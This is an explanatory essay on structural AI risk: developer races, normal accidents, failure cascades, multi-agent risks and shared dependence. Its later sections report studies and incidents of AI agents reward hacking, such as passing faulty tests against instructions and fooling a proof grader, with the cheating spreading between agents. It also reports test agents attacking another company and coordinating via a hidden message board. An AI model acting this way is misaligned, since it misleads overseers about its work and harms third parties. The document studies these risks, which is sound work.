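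*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, uses nearly the same test. It defines structural risks as harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's goals or safety controls. The paper leaves these risks out of its safety plan because they often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address.

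### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider both how AI can change the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation can change the way people build and use AI.

Nuclear deterrence is one example of how AI could create structural risk. Like Liu and colleagues, Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider that AI could help a state find its rival's hidden nuclear weapons. The rival might then lose its secure second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. In a crisis, its government would be under pressure to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have made war more likely even if it played no part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They also give less dramatic examples, such as monopolies that form because AI favours big companies.

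They illustrate structure's effect on AI with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

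The Uber case also exposes a weakness in the test, because the answer depends on who counts as the agent. Replacing one engineer would probably have changed little, since the next one would have worked under the same pressure, but a different message from the chief executive might have changed a great deal. If the agent is the whole company, a more careful Uber would have prevented this crash, though other companies would still have had reasons to cut corners. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify which person or organization they are treating as the agent.

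*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) looks for such pressures inside AI companies. It argues that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. Its evidence is a pattern common to three past technological disasters. This evidence is weak because other organisations may have had the same habits and avoided disaster.

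A legislature or regulator can change the incentives for every company in a country at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this is much harder between countries, which have no common authority. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage in speed. They also point out that rival states have sometimes cooperated, as in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

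### A race among four developers

Competition between developers is the structural cause that writers on AI discuss most, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later made the "AI race" a separate category of risk. A small example with invented numbers shows how competition can lead to harm.

Suppose four companies are developing the same kind of AI product for a market worth $100 million. Each can test its product fully, or skip the tests and finish sooner. The companies that finish first divide the market equally, and the others earn nothing. The chance of a disaster is 1 percent if the winners tested their products and 10 percent if they did not. A disaster costs each of the four companies $50 million, whoever caused it. The table gives one company's expected profit in millions of dollars, with the chance of disaster in brackets.

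| | The other three test | The other three skip tests |
|---|---|---|
| This company tests | 24.5 (1%) | −5 (10%) |
| This company skips tests | 95 (10%) | 20 (10%) |

A company that skips tests while its rivals test takes the whole $100 million but faces a 10 percent chance of losing $50 million, so its expected profit is $95 million. Skipping pays better whether its rivals test or skip, so all four companies skip and each expects $20 million. If all four tested, each would expect $24.5 million and a disaster would be a tenth as likely, but no company can bring that about alone. All four skipping is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

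Now suppose one company's board replaces a reckless chief executive with someone who insists on full testing. The company finishes late and expects to lose $5 million. The other three divide the market, and the chance of a disaster is still 10 percent. It would stay at 10 percent even if three of the four companies replaced their executives in this way. Fining every company that skips tests $75 million would lower the chance of a disaster to 1 percent, because testing would then pay better for each company whatever the others did.

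If three companies test and only one skips, stopping that company would cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, as long as the others keep testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone, which it calls the "unilateralist's curse". But each of the careful companies in this example expects to lose $5 million and could expect $45 million by skipping tests too. If a regulator closed the reckless company, any of the remaining three could gain by taking its place. An estimate of how much the closure reduces risk should therefore include how the other companies would respond.

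The size of the disaster matters too. If a disaster cost each company $1 billion instead of $50 million, a company whose rivals all tested would expect to earn $15 million by testing and only break even by skipping, so it would do best to test. If its rivals all skipped, it would do better to skip too, because it would expect to lose $75 million instead of $100 million. There would then be two equilibria, a safe one in which every company tests and a dangerous one in which every company skips. Which one they reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

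### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from the range 0 to *μ*, and can choose any safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

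A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

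*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, all the teams choose total safety and the probability is zero.

With five teams, *μ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, the probability of disaster is 60 percent. Removing one team lowers it to 50 percent, while halving the enmity among all five lowers it to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

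They also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. The most capable team always wins, so a large risk arises only when all the teams happen to be weak. When every team knows every capability, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and even two very strong teams will cut precautions if they are closely matched. However, if skill matters little and enmity is below its maximum, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

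Later models qualify the result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but have more reason to take risks when they learn they are close.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that each team chooses only once. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and by 5 percent if they keep pace with safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, restraint is worth more to both firms once that risk exceeds about 5 percent a year. Each might still be tempted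 to gain a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms always race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is intermediate, and do not race forever when it is high.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Teams that choose only once can use information to work out when cutting corners would benefit them. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can also use it to notice that a rival has sped up and to respond. AI developers can change course repeatedly, so the newer model is closer to their situation in this respect.

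### Evidence from players and companies

The models describe what calculating competitors would do, but there is little direct evidence of what people do in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

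Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between players facing a maximum risk of 60 percent and those facing 90 percent, although they had predicted that the higher risk would make players more careful. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

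The findings fit the structural account, in which the state of the competition matters more than who is competing. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in an AI race could harm everyone.

Some of the real competitors describe the same pressure. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading developers, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom" spurred by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute. He calls for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support, and that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.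 The leaders' support is weak evidence that any company would slow down alone, since every company in the four-company example skips testing even though it would prefer that all four test.

### A category or a point of view

As more people used the term, they began to disagree about what kind of thing a structural risk is. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is primarily a perspective, one that looks for incentives that make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. Any risk can be examined this way, including accidents and misuse, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural. They note that their idea is essentially the same as Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic processes".

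The Uber crash shows why such proportions fail. Leaving the brake enabled would have prevented the death, and removing the pressure on the engineers might have prevented it too. If the death required both the pressure and the decision to disable the brake, each accounts for all of the risk, and the two shares add up to 200 percent. Ord's risk factors cannot be added up for the same reason. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. That question can be answered in principle, and a government needs the answer when choosing between a new liability law and better brakes.

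Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post but claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of claim they warn against. Krueger mainly objects to dividing risks into accidents and misuse at all. Calling a catastrophe an accident suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. Calling it misuse suggests that somebody wanted it to happen, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, in which somewhat selfish people accept a risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

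Rohin Shah, first author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied under Krueger's post that with products the word "accident" often does assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" was the word that seemed to excuse everyone, because it places the fault in the situation instead of in any person or organisation. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction for a different reason. He said newcomers often assume that an AI catastrophe would need a villain, and they have to be told that it could happen against the wishes of the people who switched the system on.

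Shah is right that the word "accident" does not rule out blame, and Byrnes's distinction is useful for explaining the subject to beginners. Krueger is right that two categories are too few. An executive in the four-company race who skips tests knows that this raises the chance of a disaster to 10 percent. The executive does not want a disaster but could not be surprised by one. Lawyers would call that recklessness, which a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post listed as one of several legal grades between intent and pure accident. Blaming the executive is also compatible with a structural explanation, because the $75 million fine changes the incentives by holding each company responsible for what it does.

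Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to sort structural risks into three classes by what comes first. In one class, an existing norm or incentive leads to a dangerous use of AI. For example, programmers' custom of publishing their work can put a powerful model in the hands of a hostile state. In another, an AI system changes society first, as when social media algorithms push people towards more extreme content. The third class consists of feedback loops. For example, distrust of China led the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips, and the restrictions sped up China's own chip-making and created a black market.

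Kilian admits that this sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". Competition between developers appears both as a prior cause and as a feedback loop, and which label fits depends on where the analyst starts. Kilian also concedes that structural risks may be clearer when treated as a perspective. Looking for loops is still useful, because a measure that relieves the pressure at one step may fail if the next step restores it. Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the underlying drivers. Trust matters in the version of the race with a $1 billion disaster, where the companies have the same incentives in both equilibria and only their expectations of one another differ.

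Clarke later came to think that the abstraction mostly confuses people, and that the important point is that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three.

### The outages of November 2026

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI systems that act on their own, calls the structural risks of these systems "mostly theoretical". A run of outages in November 2026 is a more concrete case, and AI may have contributed to them indirectly.

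KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* recounts that Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages on 16 November, as did Apple, the Marriott hotel group and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, on 17 November. The organisations that explained their outages gave different causes.

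| Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| FAA | Too much data and a newly installed router, though the root cause was still unclear four days later |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| Apple | An internal update |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. In the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'* (2026), the security executive T.J. Marlin called pure coincidence statistically improbable and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out. The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that outages had not been this bad since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week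 of major outages for 13 years* (2026). Such a week is rare, but one could occur by chance over 13 years.

The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install patches to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching and that this had happened at the NSA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Senator Mark Warner described enormous pressure on companies and agencies to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once".

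Attackers add to this pressure. Google reported that attackers now use AI to work out which flaw a new patch repairs and build an attack on systems that still have the flaw. An organisation that spends two weeks testing a patch may therefore be open to attack throughout, but installing it at once is more likely to break something.

If Clayton is right, the risk of outages from hurried patching passes the one-agent test. A more patient administrator at the NSA might have avoided this outage, but would have left the agency exposed for longer. Every other organisation with the same flaws would have faced the same choice. No AI system had to malfunction, and the people using AI to look for flaws could have been trying to make systems safer. AI raised the risk by changing the situation administrators work in, much as the railways may have done for governments in 1914.

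The explanation does not easily fit the other outages. Microsoft began installing its faulty fix before the PHP alert and said AI agents had not caused the failure, though it did not say what the fix was for. The transportation secretary said the FAA's new AI tool had played no part in the grounding. Clayton also attributed all the outages to organisations patching and upgrading old systems, but this goes further than the organisations' own statements. As far as anyone has shown, Microsoft could have prevented its outage on its own through better testing.

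Organisations under the same pressure could fail in different ways, and an investigator looking for a shared supplier or a single attacker would find neither. The structural explanation is also hard to refute, because almost any run of unrelated failures would fit it. Investigators could test it by checking whether outages during patching became more common after AI began finding flaws faster, and whether the organisations that patched fastest had more of these outages.

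## How failure passes between connected systems

Bad incentives can leave many organisations fragile at once, but a failure in one harms the others only if some connection carries it to them. Sociologists first studied how failures spread inside single installations, such as nuclear plants. Economists and network scientists then worked out how far failures can spread between organisations. Recently, researchers have begun to test similar ideas on groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal.

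### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The plant's main water pumps stopped, and the backup pumps could not replace them because maintenance workers had left their valves closed. Rising pressure in the reactor opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply even though the core was losing coolant.

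Perrow's explanation depends on two properties of a system. A system has interactive complexity if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see directly. It has tight coupling if there is "no slack or buffer or give" between its parts, so that a fault in one immediately affects the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can usually see what is going wrong.

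A nuclear plant is so complex that small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that the damage spreads before anyone understands the combination. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, however carefully people run it. Safety devices help less than one might expect because each is another part that can fail or mislead operators.

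Tight coupling and complexity also call for opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control and fixed drills because there is no time to debate, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) repeats Perrow's conclusion that large organisations will remain prone to normal accidents because they cannot be both centralised and decentralised.

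Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations manage that. They studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other dangerous operations that had very few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, these organisations had different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency periods, and the best were nearly free of errors. On an aircraft carrier, for example, orders usually come down through the ranks, but during flight operations even a junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

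Their evidence is weaker for the rarest disasters, because an organisation can avoid them for decades by luck. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but a system made of reliable parts can still be dangerous. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The sensors and the software both worked as specified. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

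Perrow's theory is also hard to test. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow did not count the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion or the Chernobyl disaster as normal accidents, because they involved serious failures of management. If bad management removes a disaster from the category, few disasters can count against the theory. Unavoidable accidents could also be frequent or rare, so a plant with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would fit the theory as well as one with a risk of 1 in 100.

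### Normal accidents in AI

Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions, perhaps more fully than nuclear plants do. Machine-learning systems are opaque, so after a failure it may be unclear whether the fault lay in a sensor, the training data or an attack. Opacity also hides near misses, which engineers in other industries learn from. Where AI systems react to one another, as in cyberspace, an error may spread too quickly for a person to stop it.

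Putting a human in charge may not solve this. During the 2003 Gulf War, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after misidentifying them. Maas uses the case to illustrate automation bias, in which operators approve a machine's recommendations out of habit. A human supervisor may then prevent few errors but still be blamed for them.

Maas makes exceptions for courts, health care and transport. If a court uses a biased algorithm in sentencing, the slowness of the process gives people a chance to notice the error. In health care and transport, everyone involved also has an interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. Neither protection is available on a battlefield, where speed is an advantage and the other side wants the system to fail. Maas therefore recommends restoring some slack, for example by limiting how fast or how independently an AI system can act. *The Ethics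 of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same argument and also recommends limits on building AI into functions that society relies on.

This is an argument by analogy, and Maas calls the recommendations largely speculative, but the analogy is useful for identifying what to look for. An AI model that drafts emails is opaque but loosely coupled as long as someone reads each draft before sending it. If the model sends the emails itself and another company's model acts on them, the coupling becomes much tighter, even though neither model has changed.

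### How far a cascade goes

Perrow's theory does not predict how far a failure will spread. The simplest way to estimate this comes from the study of epidemics. Let *R* be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure then causes *R* failures on average, those cause *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

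1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

With *R* = 0.8, the expected total is 1 / 0.2 = 5. Raising *R* to 0.9 doubles the total to 10, and raising it to 0.95 doubles the total again to 20. When *R* is close to 1, slightly tighter connections can therefore make cascades much larger. Above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until no intact parts are left.

These are averages, and single cascades vary widely. Suppose the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. With *R* = 0.8, about 45 percent of first failures cause no others, and a few long chains raise the average to five. With *R* = 1.2, about 69 percent of cascades still die out by chance. The chance that three in a row all die out is about one in three, so an organisation that had seen this happen could easily and wrongly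 conclude that its system was safe.

The calculation assumes that each failure acts separately, but a company may survive the loss of one supplier and collapse after losing three. Duncan Watts modelled this in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002). Each member of the network has a threshold and fails once the fraction of its neighbours that have failed reaches it. With a threshold of 18 percent, a member with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does (20 percent), but a member with six survives the first failure (about 17 percent).

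If every member of a large random network has this threshold, a single failure can set off a global cascade only if members have between about one and six neighbours on average. With fewer links, the network splits into pieces too isolated for failure to spread between them, while with more links, too few members are vulnerable to a single failure. Just below the upper limit, almost every shock dies out quickly, but the rare one that keeps spreading reaches nearly the whole network. By then, well-connected members have several failed neighbours each, so their extra links no longer protect them.

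Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia found the same pattern for banks in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010). Suppose a bank has lent 20 percent of its assets to other banks in equal amounts, has capital worth 4 percent of its assets, and recovers nothing when a borrower defaults.

| Banks it has lent to | Loss from one default, as a share of assets | Defaults that would ruin it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1 |
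| 4 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 2% | 3 |
| 20 | 1% | 5 |

Spreading loans across many borrowers protects a bank against any one default, so contagion is less likely in a well-connected system. But a shock that ruins several banks at once can spread through the same links to many more lenders. Gai and Kapadia described such systems as robust yet fragile, much like the tied-together ladders in Arnscheidt and colleagues' comparison.

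In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May argued that regulators should require the most capital from the banks whose failure would spread furthest, just as health officials try to reach the people who infect the most others. To do this, regulators need to know which banks have lent to each other. Links between AI agents may be much harder to map, because agents can form new ones whenever they read a web page or send a message.

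### Groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the ways groups of agents can fail by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but pursue it in incompatible ways. In conflict, they have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some without being worse for others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when pricing algorithms keep prices high.

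Small experiments illustrate the first two. Hammond and colleagues trained one AI model to make way for ambulances under American driving rules and another under Indian rules, which require pulling over to the opposite side. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. On conflict, they cite a test in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of the 15 models tested, the resource survived only 54 percent of the time.

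Both experiments used models that are now old. Hammond and colleagues expect better models to miscoordinate less, because agents with the same goal gain from communicating well. But greater ability may worsen conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' goals are part of the problem.

They then list seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | How it can do harm |
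|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that others lack, which makes deception and failed bargains easier |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Developers and users keep the agents that compete best, including ruthless ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop that runs out of control |
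| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, or make threats that nobody can call off |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents together, or an attack passes from one agent to the next |

Two of these are close to the earlier theories. As an example of network effects, Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, each time in a different style. At first, a model could use the articles to answer about 96 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer under 60 percent. That is a loss of about 6 percent of the remaining facts per rewrite, which an editor checking a single rewrite might not notice.

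They also cite simulations in which one doctored image made an agent misbehave and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size, as expected when *R* is well above 1. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would reach a million.

Destabilising dynamics are closer to tight coupling. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, for instance, trading algorithms worsened a sudden fall in American share prices. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require automatic pauses when agents' behaviour crosses a set limit, which would restore some of the slack that Perrow thought tightly coupled systems lacked.

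Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, focus on emergent behaviour, which nobody could deduce from a system's parts because it arises from their interaction. They borrow Jochen Fromm's classification of systems by feedback. In the simplest type, such as a mechanical watch, the parts affect the whole but not the reverse. In the second type, the whole also affects the parts. The system may stabilise if some of this feedback amplifies changes and some dampens them, but changes can grow out of control if all of it amplifies them, as in a nuclear chain reaction. A third type, such as social media, has many feedback loops, and a fourth produces new kinds of system, such as life or culture.

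Darius and colleagues consider runaway feedback a potential source of systemic risk. For example, AI models produce false statements that end up on the web, where developers gather data to train new models. If people correct the mistakes first, quality can hold steady, but otherwise each generation of models may be worse than the last.

They name "strong coupling" as another risk, meaning that agents are so similar and rely on one another so much that they copy harmful behaviour. This is different from Perrow's tight coupling. They also warn, much as Leveson does, that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. This happens either when the agents interact in a way nobody anticipated or when something unexpected travels along a known connection.

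Much of the evidence Darius and colleagues offer consists of scenarios they constructed, including one about an electricity grid run partly by AI agents. If thousands of household agents see a low price and charge their batteries at the same moment, demand jumps, the price rises, and all of them start selling. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, but together they have made the grid less stable. The scenario shows that such a failure is possible, though not how likely it is. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that a system's structure can indicate what kind of effect to expect, but not the specific effect.

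### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School directly tested one form of contagion, the spread of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80 percent of the agents were separate sessions of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

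Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of one another's work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code would be labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. After a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when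 the record contained only honest work.

In later experiments Vaid wrote the record in advance and varied how many accepted cheats it contained.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came with the first cheat. In this respect, the cheating spread more like an infection, where one contact may be enough, than like a failure among high-threshold members in Watts's model. Susceptibility also varied by AI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

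Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record may have helped them by showing working code, however that code was labelled. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent when it did.

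The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network, and did not label any work as accepted. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30.

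The gap between 44 and 2 percent does not measure copying alone. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheater's work, but 11 percent of the 191 live agents is about 21, so some of the cheating must have started elsewhere. Vaid found a possible reason in a separate experiment. Fourteen percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. Neighbours in the networks may therefore have cheated partly because they had seen the same failures, which would be closer to a common-mode failure than to a cascade. The experiments with prepared records avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

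On the second problem used in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. But the figure fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore stop cheating from spreading in many cases, at least if their shared files do not preserve the cheat itself.

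A separate experiment suggests that cheating can spread quickly when agents do share such files. A swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. According to the technology site tbreak, the trick spread through the swarm's shared library and helped to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected, such as by checking the false proofs or warning others, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

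Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in 2026 attacked another company, Hugging Face, and coordinated through a hidden message board. In their written reasoning, some agents cited the actions of other agents as a reason to continue. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read the messages may have been the ones most likely to misbehave anyway. Anderson concludes that it is not yet clear how strongly misbehavior spreads between agents.

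Estimating *R* for agents in ordinary use would require knowing how often they read one another's work, how often they copy what they find, and how often somebody removes it in time. Vaid's experiments measure how often agents copy one kind of cheating on programming problems, usually after Vaid had planted the first cheat. They also don't track what happens to the code after it is submitted. To cause a failure in society that is systemic by spread, bad code would still have to pass other checks, enter a service that people depend on, and make that service fail in a way that brings down others.

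## Shared dependence: many failures from one cause

In Vaid's experiments, cheating could spread only because agents saw one another's work. Organisations with no contact can still fail together if they rely on the same supplier, software or way of making decisions. These common-mode failures require different precautions from cascades, and a small calculation shows why.

### Ten firms and one supplier

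Suppose ten firms each have a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and they fail independently. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose that all ten depend on one supplier, which also has a 1 percent chance of failing, and that nothing else can stop them. The expected number of failures is still 0.1 a year, but the chance that all ten fail together is 1 percent.

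| | Independent firms | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Shared dependence can look safer than it is. A regulator who watched the firms for ten years would have a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures if the firms shared a supplier, compared with 37 percent if they failed independently.

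How much this matters depends on whether ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one. They often do, because when only one firm fails, its customers can go to the other nine. If the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one costs $1 million and ten cost $100 million, the expected harm is about $109,000 a year for independent firms and $1 million a year for firms that share a supplier.

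A cascade, by contrast, raises the expected number of failures, from 0.1 to about 0.2 if each failure causes 0.5 more on average. Rescuing the first firm in a cascade protects the rest, but rescuing one firm after their shared supplier has failed doesn't help the other nine.

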